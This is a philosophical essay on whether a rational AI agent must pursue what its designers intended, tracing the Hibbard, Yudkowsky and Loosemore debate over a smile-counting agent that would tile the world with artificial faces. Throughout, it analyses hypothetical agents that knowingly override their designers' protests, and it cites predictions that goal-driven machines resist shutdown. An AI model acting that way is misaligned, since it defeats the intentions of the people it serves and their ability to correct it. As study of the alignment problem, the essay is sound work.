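# Must a rational agent aim at what its designer intended?

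## What is being asked, and where did the question come from?

People who build a goal-directed machine intend it to do something, but it may end up pursuing something else. Since the early 2000s, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed about what a very intelligent machine would do once it noticed the difference. Some hold that it would have to do what its makers intended. On this view, a machine that understood that its goal misstated their wishes, and pursued it anyway, would be contradicting itself or would be too inept to do much damage. Critics answer that a machine acts on whatever goal it has, and that knowing its makers wanted something else does not by itself change that goal. If the first group is right, mistakes in stating a goal should tend to correct themselves as machines become more intelligent. If the critics are right, designers have to get the goal right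 themselves or find a way to make the machine want correction.

### Terms

An *agent*, in this debate, is anything that chooses between courses of action according to how it expects them to turn out. The word implies nothing about consciousness. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, such that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Since an agent can rarely be sure what an action will bring about, the standard theory has it weight each outcome's number by that outcome's probability and take the action with the highest total:

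$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to outcome $o$ if it does $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

Richard Loosemore, then a researcher at Wells College in New York State, is the main advocate of the view that a machine would contradict itself by ignoring its makers' intentions. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) describes the kind of system that most of the alarming scenarios assume, which stores goal statements, breaks each goal into subgoals, and tries to maximise an expected utility function. He doubts that a general intelligence would look like this. He prefers a design that spreads its motivation over a great many weak constraints and does not rely on explicit utility calculations. A utility function is still the clearest way to describe what an agent prefers, provided it is not taken as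 a claim about how every mind works internally.

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. Most people want money instrumentally, for what it buys. A *meta-goal* is a goal about the agent's own goals, such as revising them under certain conditions. A smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes has one. The meta-goal in dispute is the *conformity goal*, the goal of doing what one's designer intended. An agent can obey its designer without having the conformity goal. If it obeys only because the designer can switch it off, its obedience is instrumental and will last about as long as the designer has that power.

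### Help and Tile

Suppose designers tell an agent to make people happy, but the agent ranks outcomes by counting smiles. It can choose between two plans. Help improves people's lives in ways they welcome, and Tile covers the world with artificial smiling faces.

| Plan | Smiles | Designers' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 50 | 10 |
| Tile | 1,000,000 | −100 |

The agent can predict both columns, so it knows what its designers would think of Tile and could report the −100 if they asked. But its utility function is the smile column, where Tile's lead is so large that doubts about whether the plan would work hardly matter. If Tile either succeeded completely or produced no smiles, the agent would prefer it to a certain 50 smiles at any chance of success above 50 in 1,000,000, or one in 20,000. The two columns use different units, and nothing so far establishes how, or whether, the agent should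 trade one against the other.

An agent too weak to carry out Tile would choose Help, and its designers would see the behaviour they had hoped for. Good behaviour in a weak agent is therefore poor evidence of which column it cares about.

The example distinguishes three things that people ordinarily call "the goal" without separating them. The designers' intention is that people should be happy, including everything the designers would take that to involve. The specification is the goal as they wrote, coded or rewarded it, which here is the instruction to make people happy. The third is the goal the agent actually pursues, which is to produce smiles.

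A specification can fail to capture the designer's intention before any agent acts on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates this with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified result occurs. A man in a wheelchair uses it to save his mother from a burning building. He cannot type "save her" into it, so he specifies that the farther she is from the building's centre, the better. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. The pump has no mind and cannot have misunderstood him; the error was in his specification, which left out that he wanted her alive.

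In Help and Tile, the written instruction is unobjectionable, and the problem is a mismatch between the instruction and the scoring. The dispute in the literature is partly about machines and partly about the word "goal", which the two sides tend to use for different things. Loosemore uses it for the English directive. On that usage, a machine that proposes to drug everyone into bliss has drawn an absurd inference from "maximize human happiness", and it is fair to ask how a superintelligence could reason so badly. Yudkowsky uses the word for the code that ranks outcomes, and on that usage the machine never drew an inference from the English sentence.

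### What "must" could mean

Someone who says that the agent must choose Help may mean that the agent would contradict itself by choosing Tile. To prove this, they would have to show that the agent's existing beliefs and preferences are logically inconsistent.

The claim may instead be about practical competence, that an agent that got human happiness so badly wrong would get other things wrong too, and would never become able to cover the world with anything. Logic alone cannot settle this, because it depends on how capable systems acquire their abilities and on whether the fault that makes an agent count smiles would also impair its understanding of physics or its planning.

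"Must" may instead express a norm of reason, meaning that the agent ought to serve its designer's intention whatever the agent wants. A proof of this claim would have to establish a reason that binds even an agent with no desire to comply.

An argument for one of these does not establish another. A chess player can have consistent beliefs and lose every game, and a brilliant surgeon can hold contradictory opinions about medicine and still operate well. A careful forger can be both consistent and competent, yet most people would say that he ought to stop. So even if Tile involved no contradiction, the agent might still be violating a norm. And if every smile-counter turned out to be too clumsy to be dangerous, that would have no bearing on whether a competent one would be irrational.

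Writers on this question move between these readings, sometimes within a page. Loosemore first complains of a glaring inconsistency between two descriptions of the same machine, as intelligent enough to be unstoppable and as believing that benevolence might involve forcing something violent on people against their will. That inconsistency, if it is one, is in the storyteller's account of what the machine can do, so this is a point about competence. Later in the paper he makes a point about consistency, locating a contradiction inside the machine between its behaviour and its knowledge of its own fallibility. He expressly does not rely on the norm, writing that critics of the scenarios need not say anything about human values or morality.

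Designers might also build in the conformity goal. If they did this properly, the agent would choose Help, but it would do so because they had given it that goal. Their success would not show that a rational agent without the goal is making a mistake.

The background to this question includes the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. It is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how often they would occur.

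### How the dispute arose

The smiling faces come from a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In the journal *Computer Graphics*, he suggested that designers should give intelligent machines emotions instead of laws. They would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour produced it.

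Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), objected to this design on an internet mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that quintillions of "tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a value just as well, and that the design would appear to work until the AI had the power to replace people with them. Hibbard replied the next day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), that this described a stimulus-response loop and had nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions, and that its model would come to equate human happiness with family life, food and shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He gave the example of a baby, who loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and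 whose simple values grow into a rich set of values about her. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value of his own, and that it had never tempted him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

This may well be true of babies, but Hibbard said the same elaboration "will happen in any truly intelligent AI", and the message gives no mechanism that would carry it over from human infants to machines in general. A better model of the world would certainly teach the agent in the example what people's lives are like. The dispute is about whether it would also change what the agent counts.

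The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. In the chapter, an AI whose values are fixed by a trained smile recogniser ends up tiling the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in *Re: Two draft papers* that Yudkowsky had confused the proposal with some failed army experiments on neural networks. He also objected that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation, since anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human being. Finally, he said Yudkowsky had ignored his revised design of 2004, in which the machine would keep learning what happiness is, with the agreement of the people it recognised serving as reinforcement.

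Yudkowsky (2006), in his reply under the same heading, said that the difficulty was general to supervised learning, in which a system is trained on labelled examples. Early on, he argued, the AI cannot make molecular smiley-faces, so nobody corrects it for counting one as a smile. Once it can, a vast number of them will outweigh its makers' frowns. He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 design. He also rejected the idea that the AI would notice and correct the mistake, since nobody hands an AI its code to review and return if the results are bad; as he wrote, "The AI *is* the code".

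Hibbard (2006) then put his objection in the form that later writers took up. He argued in *Reply to AIRisk* that the scenario needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley-face from a human face. A few days earlier, he had instead complained about poor implementation of the recogniser, the part that fixes the machine's values. That complaint amounts to a forecast that designers will be good at their jobs. In the new version, he infers that the recogniser would be accurate from the intelligence of the whole machine. This inference needs an argument, because an AI might easily tell smiley-faces from people while its recogniser still scored both as smiles.

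Still, Hibbard had a fair point. The draft did rely on a classifier misclassifying an unfamiliar object, and he objected that a few specific examples do not demonstrate a general problem (quoted in Yudkowsky's second reply, 12 June 2006). Help and Tile avoids that part of the dispute by stipulating that the agent knows exactly what it is doing.

The chapter came out in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in a volume that Bostrom co-edited. In 2011 Yudkowsky returned to the exchange in a conference paper, which Loosemore quotes at length. Yudkowsky said that people who share Hibbard's reaction imagine a ghost in the machine that reads its own code and reinterprets it kindly. He allowed that designers could try to write an instruction telling the machine to do what they mean, but warned that they could get that code wrong too.

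The problem reached a wider public in 2012, when Gary Marcus wrote in an online column for the *New Yorker* that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore replied with "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. On 6 September 2013 Rob Bensinger answered him on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded, in a post whose title, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", states the critics' position. Loosemore protested in the comments that Bensinger had missed his argument.

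Loosemore restated it for a 2014 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He now called the whole class of scenarios logically incoherent, and predicted that a machine built along such lines would detect the contradiction in its design and modify itself to be safe. LessWrong's readers argued over the paper in an open thread on the site. A hostile commenter said it was a tautology that an agent is bound only by its own goals. A defender replied that Loosemore meant a machine that refines its goals with the same mechanisms it uses to improve everything else, so if it failed at one, it would also fail at the other. The commenter was arguing about consistency and the defender about competence, which may be why neither conceded.

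A version of the paper appeared on LessWrong in 2015. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* says that by then the nightmare scenarios were saturating the popular press and Stephen Hawking had voiced concern. Yudkowsky was still correcting readers in May 2024, when he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay had never been about what a superintelligence could not predict or understand. He wrote that its point about the complexity of human values concerns what people would have to get such a machine to want.

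## Does an agent contradict itself by pursuing a goal its designer did not intend?

The most serious charge against the smile-counting agent is that it contradicts itself. If the charge were correct, nobody would need to study real machines to settle the matter, because contradictory beliefs are a defect in any machine, however skilled. Loosemore makes the charge against one kind of machine, and his argument depends on his assumptions about how that machine is built.

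### Two designs for a mind

Loosemore calls the first design Canonical Logical AI. Its basic elements, called atoms, each stand for something in the world, and an engineer could say what each one represents. Logical machinery joins the atoms into propositions, gives each proposition a degree of truth, and derives new propositions by rules that preserve truth. The atoms have no active machinery inside them, which keeps their combinations predictable. The machine's goals are propositions in the same format as its beliefs, and a separate system plans how to achieve them. Designers may add a neural network for vision without changing the logical core.

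Loosemore calls the alternative Swarm Relaxation Intelligence. Its atoms contain active machinery and need not represent anything individually. Each atom keeps adjusting its state to fit the others under many weak constraints, which the system tries to satisfy but can override. The network settles into whatever arrangement satisfies the constraints best overall. In human vision, for example, many small clues settle into one interpretation of a scene without any single clue deciding it. Motivation would work the same way, so no single goal statement could determine the system's behavior on its own. Loosemore counts about seven billion general intelligences of the swarm type, all of them people, and none of the logical type.

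In his argument, the fault lies in the logical design. He says that writers who worry about such machines assume that once the machine has reached a conclusion, nothing else it knows can overturn it. He calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under the doctrine, the machine may attach a probability to a conclusion, but it cannot treat a protest or contrary evidence as a sign that its own reasoning went wrong. He contrasts this with the swarm design, a mind in which context always counts, and he expects the faulty machine to turn itself into one.

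### The argument in steps

With Tile standing in for the dopamine drip, the reasoning that *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* calls "the heart of the argument" runs as follows:

1. The agent knows that its reasoning sometimes goes wrong, and that faults in its design are one cause.
2. Its reasoning leads it to conclude that it should carry out Tile.
3. Its designers tell it that Tile conflicts with their intentions because of a design fault.
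4. So the agent has strong evidence that its conclusion is wrong.
5. It carries out Tile anyway, as if the conclusion could not be wrong.
6. To act like that is to hold that its conclusions are never wrong.
7. Nobody can consistently hold that their conclusions are sometimes wrong and also never wrong.

Loosemore supports the first premise in detail. The machine will know that many of its abstract atoms have no clear reference, such as "infelicity", where it may be unable to point to an instance and be sure it is one. It will also know that new information can overturn old, that its probabilities contain errors, that updates to its reasoning engine can have unexpected effects, and that if a search is cut short for lack of computing resources, the answer may depend on where it stopped. Any machine as intelligent as its makers would know these things about itself. The seventh premise is also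 hard to fault. The problems are in the steps to the fourth and sixth premises.

In the first premise, reasoning "goes wrong" when it produces something false, but in the fourth, the conclusion is "wrong" because the designers did not want it. Loosemore treats these two senses as the same in an imagined conversation. The programmers remind the machine that its reasoning can clash violently with empirical evidence, then offer a clash with their intentions as "a perfect example of such an error". But their disapproval is not evidence against anything that led the agent to choose Tile. The agent correctly believes that Tile would yield a million smiles and that its designers would hate it, and their protest confirms the second belief.

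Consistency has an exact meaning in logic. A set of statements is consistent if there is some possible situation in which all of them are true together. The agent in the example could assert these three:

- I was meant to make people happy.
- I rank outcomes by the number of smiles.
- Tile produces more smiles than Help.

Help and Tile describes a situation in which all three claims are true, so they are consistent. People are often in the same position. A woman can say without contradiction that her parents raised her to be a lawyer and that she is a musician.

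Adding "My designers know better than I do what makes people happy" does not produce an inconsistency either, because the agent does not rank outcomes by happiness. Adding "I always prefer the plan my designers intended" would produce one. Given what the designers intended, this statement implies that the agent prefers Help, while its ranking by smiles implies that it prefers Tile. But this statement is the conformity goal, so assuming it here would beg the question.

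One reader of *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* made much the same point with arbitrary labels. In the reader's example, programmers want benevolence and write code that maximises something called B001. The machine may well discover that people meant something else, B002. The reader asked why a machine programmed to maximise B001 would change itself to maximise B002. Loosemore answered that he had used "benevolence" in its ordinary sense, that his essay was about the gap between that sense and the code, and that the reader was pre-empting the discussion.

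A second reader then accused Loosemore of equivocation. Loosemore had described an AI that believes benevolence might involve forcing something violent on people. That belief is true if "benevolence" means whatever the code defines. If the word has its ordinary meaning, nothing in the story shows that the AI holds the belief, since its actions reveal only what its code favours. This objection succeeds, and Loosemore dismissed it as pedantry without answering it. But the same reader conceded that Loosemore had a fair complaint about how the scenario was worded. It came from an FAQ by a writer named Muehlhauser, which described a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence" that might rewire people to be happiest sitting in jars. A machine that would do that is not benevolent in the ordinary sense, so the description contradicts itself, though rewording it removes the contradiction.

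### Wrong facts, wrong means and unwanted goals

The smile-counting agent can make mistakes about facts, such as believing it has material for a million artificial faces when it has enough for ten. It can also make mistakes about means, such as choosing Tile when a different use of the same material would yield two million smiles. In either case it would do worse by its own count, so it would have reason to welcome a correction. Designers who object that smiles are not happiness are right that the agent's goal is not the one they had in mind, but they have not pointed out a mistake of either kind.

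In the discussion under his essay, Loosemore offered a simpler case that shows why the difference matters. A superintelligent gardener's goal is to pick strawberries, and its planner concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The gardener knows that the strawberries will reach the kitchen as smears of charcoal, and it can hear the people there protesting. Loosemore is right that going ahead would be absurd, but it would be absurd because the gardener wants strawberries and will end up without any, which is an error about means. The case would resemble Tile only if the gardener's utility function counted the smears as picked strawberries. The protests would then not be evidence about whether the flamethrower served its goal.

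In a 2013 discussion of his own post, Bensinger answered a critic of the disaster scenarios who had asked how an AI could make itself superhumanly powerful if it did not care about avoiding mistakes like a phone's autocorrect changing "meditating" to "masturbating". Bensinger replied that this is a mistake only to someone who values what the writer meant. He distinguished beliefs, which represent the world and can be false, from behaviour that represents nothing and so is neither true nor false, though people may judge it good or bad by their own standards. He inferred that a machine whose final goal was to produce the output of a present-day autocorrect would never improve the algorithm, because an improved algorithm would give different output.

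The example does not fit his argument cleanly. An ordinary autocorrect program tries to estimate which word the user had in mind, so an embarrassing substitution is often a false estimate as well as unwanted behaviour. Bensinger allowed that such errors may come from false beliefs. The two machines still differ in how a correction bears on their goals. Telling a machine which word the user meant gives it the information it needs if its goal is to produce that word, but gives it a true and irrelevant fact if its goal is to reproduce today's autocorrect output. Both machines could produce the same wrong word, so an observer could not tell them apart from one garbled message.

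Another commenter in that discussion described a program that uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a tennis ball so that a racket can hit it back. The program calculates the path perfectly, but the racket dodges the ball every time because someone mistakenly inserted an instruction not to hit it. The false belief in this story is the programmer's belief about what the program would do.

### Acting as though one could not be wrong

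Loosemore's best reply defends the sixth premise. When a reader suggested that by "logical infallibility" he really meant rigid goals, he said that rigidity was not the issue. He had in mind an agent that knows its programming is poor and that it is hardwired to follow it anyway, foresees the catastrophe and goes ahead. Even if such an agent never asserts that its planner is always right, it acts as though it believed so, and he counted that as an implicit belief.

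Inferring an agent's beliefs from its behavior is a respectable method. If a man says the ice is safe but will not step onto it, most people conclude that he does not think it is safe. Decision theorists likewise often infer what agents believe from what they choose. If an agent always behaves as if its planner were infallible, it would be odd to deny that it believes this merely because it has never said so.

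A choice depends on desires as well as beliefs. An agent that chooses Tile might want people to be happy and be unshakeably sure that tiling will make them so, or it might want smiles and have ordinary confidence in its plan. New evidence can distinguish the two. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that Tile will work, so it expects 900,000 smiles on average (assuming failure produces none). Then it learns that its factory is almost certain to break down, and its confidence falls to one in 100,000. Tile would now produce 10 smiles on average and Help would produce 50, so an agent that wants smiles switches to Help. An agent that treated its conclusions as beyond correction would continue with Tile. The agent that wants smiles therefore does not act as though its planner were infallible. It changes its plans whenever evidence bears on how many smiles they will produce, and it ignores the designers'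 protest because the protest has no bearing on that number.

An agent can also act on a conclusion while accepting that it might be mistaken. A commenter with long experience of numerical optimisation told Loosemore that any system that acts is only doing the best it can with what it knows at the time. A pharmacist may know that one label in ten thousand is wrong and still hand over the bottle. If someone tells her that this particular label is wrong, she will check it, because she wants the customer to have the right medicine. Loosemore's programmers are giving a specific warning like this one, which makes his case stronger than a general reminder that everyone makes mistakes would. But the smile-counter does not share the programmers' goal, so it lacks the pharmacist's kind of reason to act on the warning.

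One reader said that the Doctrine was completely crazy and that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser did not believe it at all. Loosemore replied that he had asked Steve Omohundro about it, whose 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* predicts that goal-driven machines will resist being turned off and try to acquire resources. He said Omohundro accepted "without hesitation" that the Doctrine was implicit in all the types of AI that he and the others were talking about. This report is second-hand, and it does not say which version of the Doctrine Omohundro had in mind. If the Doctrine means that a machine will not change its final goal merely because its designers object, he could accept it without admitting to any contradiction. If it means that a machine cannot doubt its own conclusions, it does conflict with what the machine knows about itself, but maximising expected utility does not require it.

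Loosemore also cites Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), which imagines a "Golem Genie" with enormous power that recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, and so acts in ways that violate common sense. Loosemore takes this literalness for a clear statement of the Doctrine. But the passage is about what the genie values, and it does not imply that the genie has any particular confidence in its reasoning. A note in the paper supports this reading, since it describes a future AI whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs". An agent with such a function could be as doubtful as anyone about how to bring those states about.

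### Are the agent's preferences coherent?

An agent could have consistent beliefs and still want things that do not fit together. The standard test for this comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They worked out what an agent's preferences must be like for a utility function to represent them. The options include gambles as well as certain outcomes. In the usual modern statement there are four conditions, or axioms:

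- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble offering some chance of A to one offering the same chance of B, when the two gambles are otherwise identical.

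An agent meets all four conditions if and only if it acts to maximise the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

It is easy to check the smile-counting agent against the axioms. Write $S(A)$ for the expected number of smiles from option $A$, and assume that this is always a finite number. The agent prefers whichever option has the higher $S$. Any two numbers can be compared, so its preferences are complete. If one number is at least as large as a second, and the second at least as large as a third, then the first is at least as large as the third, so they are transitive. For continuity, suppose $S(A) > S(B) > S(C)$. The agent is indifferent between $B$ and a gamble that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise, when

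$$p = \frac{S(B) - S(C)}{S(A) - S(C)}$$

If $A$ is Tile, $B$ is Help and $C$ is an outcome with no smiles, $p$ is the one in 20,000 found earlier. For independence, mix $A$ and $B$ with the same third option in the same proportions, where $p$ is above zero:

$$S(pA + (1-p)C) - S(pB + (1-p)C) = p\,[S(A) - S(B)]$$

The third option cancels out, and multiplying by a positive $p$ does not change which side is larger. The agent's preference between the gambles therefore matches its preference between $A$ and $B$, and the agent satisfies all four axioms.

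The same proof works for an agent that ranks outcomes by its designers' approval and for one that wants as few smiles as possible. It assumes only that the agent gives each outcome a number and compares averages. The axioms restrict how an agent's preferences relate to one another, but not which outcomes it ranks highest, and none of them refers to anyone else's preferences.

Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires all four axioms, and completeness in particular has many critics. But dropping an axiom would not make the smile-counter irrational, because it would still satisfy the rest. To show that its preferences are irrational, a critic would have to add a condition and defend it.

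An agent can fail the test. Suppose it prefers Tile to Help, Help to asking for instructions, and asking for instructions to Tile. These preferences violate transitivity, and the agent might pay a small fee for each swap until it was back where it started, with less money. Designers could build such an agent by accident if they installed smile-counting and approval-seeking as separate goals without a stable rule for trading one against the other. In this case, it is quite plausible that the agent would find the fault in its own design and want to repair it. But it could do so by giving up approval, giving up smiles, or adopting a stable rule for trading between them. The axioms permit any of these repairs, so the incoherence gives the agent a reason to change something, but not a reason to side with its designers in particular.

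### Would it redesign itself?

The redesign that Loosemore predicts would turn a Canonical Logical AI into a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* explains how this would happen. Developers already put sanity checks into their systems, and these take over more of the design as they grow more sophisticated. The two architectures are therefore the ends of a continuum, and an AI becomes a swarm intelligence once sanity checks are all it does. Anyone close to building a human-level logical AI would use it to help with its own redesign. It would recommend the swarm design because it foresaw its own instability, without appealing to human values. After the redesign, the code that checks plans against the designers' intentions would have final control over them.

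A machine with a hardwired belief in its own infallibility would have good reason to remove that belief, which is false and would spoil its plans. After the repair, it could still judge outcomes by the number of smiles, but with sensible doubts about its planner. It would inspect the factory more carefully before it started tiling. The repair does not give its designers a veto. An agent that expects a million smiles without a veto and 50 with one can decline to install it and still be stable.

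A swarm architecture might still make a bad goal less likely. When a commenter suggested that a swarm intelligence could weigh its constraints badly and decide to sterilise people, Loosemore answered that thousands of constraints would have to fail at once, and independently of one another. This is a strong reply if the failures are independent. With 1,001 constraints, each having a one in ten chance of pointing the wrong way, the probability that most of them do is negligible. But constraints that come from a common source can fail together, and then having many of them gives much less protection. If designers derived all 1,001 from photographs of smiling people, they might all favour smiles.

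Critics also accused Loosemore of making a "No True Scotsman" argument. The name comes from a story about a man who claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge and, when shown one who does, says that no *true* Scotsman would. Critics said Loosemore had likewise simply decided that nothing stupid enough to choose the dopamine drip could count as a superintelligence.

Loosemore replied with an analogy in which one person claims that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, and another says that no true sea slug could have done it. The second person commits no fallacy, because a sea slug's soft mouth cannot get through bone. Loosemore maintained that he too had independent grounds, from working out what the machines in the scenarios would have to be like.

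This is a good answer to the charge. It is fair to exclude a supposed counterexample for a reason other than the wish to save the claim, and Loosemore offers two. The first is the contradiction, which does not arise for an agent that counts smiles. The second is about competence. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he argues that a machine that ignored a glaring inconsistency on this occasion had probably ignored others throughout its childhood, and then it could hardly have become superintelligent.

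### When the agent has to interpret its goal

The smile-counter has a definite utility function because the example gives it one. Loosemore's logical machine instead stores its goal as a statement, in the same format as its beliefs, and knows that its abstract atoms may have no clear reference. This difference helps his argument. Suppose the statement says to make people happy, and the machine's final goal is to bring about whatever "happy" means when its designers use it. The machine then has to work out what the word refers to, and it can get this wrong.

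For such an agent, a protest from the designers is evidence about its own goal. Say it starts out 90% confident that "happy" means smiling, and gives the remaining 10% to the reading on which people's lives go well. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the designers would object to Tile if they had meant smiling, and a 99% chance if they had meant the other thing. They object. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, its confidence in the smiling interpretation should fall to

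$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.083$$

or about one in twelve. This does not settle which plan it should choose, because the two interpretations score plans in different units. But if it heard the objection, accepted those figures and remained 90% confident, it would be making just the kind of mistake that Loosemore describes, treating a conclusion as settled when its own evidence told against it.

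## Can the conformity goal be derived from an agent's own utility function?

An agent that revises its reading of "happy" when its designers object must already want to do what they meant by the word. The smile-counter does not want that, and its beliefs and preferences are consistent. An advocate of the conformity goal therefore has to find another reason for it to change, and the natural place to look is its utility function. Perhaps an agent that cares only about smiles would still produce more of them by adopting its designers' aims.

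In the 2014 open thread, the commenter who attacked Loosemore's paper argued that an agent cannot derive the conformity goal from a utility function that lacks it. If doing what the designers intended is already among the agent's goals, somebody put it there, and the agent conforms for the same sort of reason that another agent makes paperclips. If it is not, nothing will lead the agent to adopt it, since the agent uses its existing goals to decide what to do, including what to do to its own code. A machine that "wants" to improve its goals must therefore have a meta-goal of improving them, which stays fixed while the goals below it change. The commenter compared a conformity goal that overrides the agent's goals without being one of them to a largest integer that is missing from the list of integers.

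Loosemore replied that the machine in the stories has a goal such as "maximize human pleasure", which already directs it towards people's desires, so that "by definition it cares". But a goal can be about people without being about their wishes, as with a tobacco company that pays very close attention to people in order to maximise its number of smokers.

His longer and more interesting reply is that any short goal statement stands for a huge context of considerations that nobody could write out in full, and that this context is the real goal. The machine knows this from experience, because it writes short goal statements for itself all the time. It also knows that taking them literally can produce plans that defeat their purpose. So it doesn't need an extra goal to make it check its top-level goal against the context behind it, because it needs that habit anyway.

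An agent's own utility function can give it a reason to follow the intention behind a goal if the agent wrote that goal itself. Suppose the smile-counter, while building its factory for artificial faces, leaves itself a note to order screws. Screws of the wrong size would satisfy the note but delay the factory, so the agent has its own reason to recall what the note was for. Its final goal is different because it doesn't want smiles for any further purpose. It can work out why its designers chose that goal, but acting on their reasons gains it no smiles. Loosemore more or less accepted this. He wrote "I concede the point absolutely" about the claim that a system would not care about human intentions if it really did whatever its goal engine dictated. He argued instead that such a system would be too muddled to become superintelligent.

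### Kruel's proof

Alexander Kruel, a blogger who defended Loosemore in the same thread, tried to derive the good behaviour formally. He started from four premises:

1. The AI has superhuman intelligence.
2. It wants to optimise its influence on the world, which means being rational both in its beliefs and in its choice of means.
3. It is fallible, since damage or limited resources can lead it into mistakes.
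4. Its behaviour is not completely hard-coded, so any final goal leaves it with various sets of instrumental goals to choose from.

He claimed to prove that such an AI, if its makers gave it the goal of making humans happy, would not tile the universe with smiley faces. He argued by contradiction, supposing that it did. Human brains and literature are physical phenomena, and they are evidence that tiling is the wrong interpretation of a goal that came from humans and concerns human psychology. An AI that wants to be rational, is intelligent enough to find this evidence and knows that it can make mistakes should never have adopted that interpretation, so the supposition contradicts the premises.

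Much of this is sound, including the claim that the AI would learn from brains and books what people mean by happiness. But the proof must also connect what the AI believes to what it does, and calling tiling a "wrong interpretation" obscures that missing step, much as the word "wrong" did in Loosemore's argument. Tiling is a course of action, and it counts as an interpretation only if the agent is trying to carry out an instruction. In that case, the agent's own goal makes the speaker's meaning the standard of success. The smile-counter has no such goal, so it is not interpreting anything when it chooses Tile.

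*Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, makes the same point about a machine whose goal is to make titanium cubes. The machine correctly works out which actions lead to more cubes. It did not arrive at that goal by asking what it should pursue and getting the answer wrong.

Whether Kruel's proof begs the question depends on what it means to give the AI the goal of making humans happy. It might mean that the AI wants to find out what its makers meant by those words and do that. The conclusion then follows fairly well, but the AI had something very close to the conformity goal from the start. Or it might mean that the makers wrote some code that they hoped would capture human happiness. The four premises then do not connect the AI's choices to what its makers wanted. The conclusion needs a fifth premise, that the AI aims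 at what they meant, and anyone who supplies it without noticing begs the question.

Kruel argued for the first reading. If someone tells a machine to build a hotel, he said, the instruction does not specify whether the hotel should be a few nanometres across or reach into orbit. The machine has to choose, and he asked why it would choose disastrously. He added that people want general intelligence so that they can hand over this kind of work. The makers of a simple program for designing comfortable chairs would have to define "comfortable" themselves, whereas a general AI could find a better definition than they could write.

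This is a fair description of a machine that starts from an English sentence. A utility function does not leave the same kind of gap. If it assigns maximum utility to anything with rooms and a reception desk, whatever the size, the agent will build the cheapest thing that qualifies, which may well be the tiny one. The agent does not have to decide what "hotel" means, because the function in effect already defines it, though badly.

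Kruel's opponent conceded that people would probably be fine if the code really told the machine to interpret the words "make humans happy in a way they'd reflectively approve of beforehand" and act on the result. In his example, a simple program starts out believing that dopamine drips are the way to make people happy, then becomes more intelligent and realises its mistake. It can do so because its code never defined happiness as the effect of the drip. But he thought it very unlikely that anyone would write such code, just as a spell-checker's code does not contain the sentence "correct all spelling mistakes". He and Kruel therefore agreed on what each kind of machine would do, but disagreed about which kind engineers would build. His forecast is dated in one respect, since people now direct AI systems in ordinary English, although a system can accept English instructions without having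 the final goal of carrying them out.

### Intelligence as a property of the whole system

Kruel also objected to the dilemma itself. He said that his visual cortex does not work as it does because of any goal he has. Similarly, he argued, a general intelligence would act intelligently without having that as a goal in its utility function, unless "utility function" were defined broadly enough to cover all of the machine's code. Loosemore had said something similar about logical consistency, which he considered part of a logical AI's architecture rather than one of its goals.

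They are right about this, and it shows that the dilemma is stated too crudely. Much of an agent's behaviour comes from how it works rather than from its goals. For example, an agent can update its beliefs on evidence without having a goal of doing so. An engineer could build in conformity the same way, using a mechanism outside the utility function that replaces the agent's scoring rule whenever the agent learns that its designers meant something else.

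But somebody would still have to build that mechanism, unless it comes with intelligence. The ability to work out what a sentence means plausibly does come with intelligence, but Kruel himself said that this ability is not a goal, while caring to carry the sentence out "comes closer to what can be called a goal". On his account, then, a generally intelligent agent would know what its designers intended, but it would need something more like a goal to act on that knowledge. His claim that an AI would need "selective" stupidity to do something other than what they intended is about capability, and does not explain where that goal would come from.

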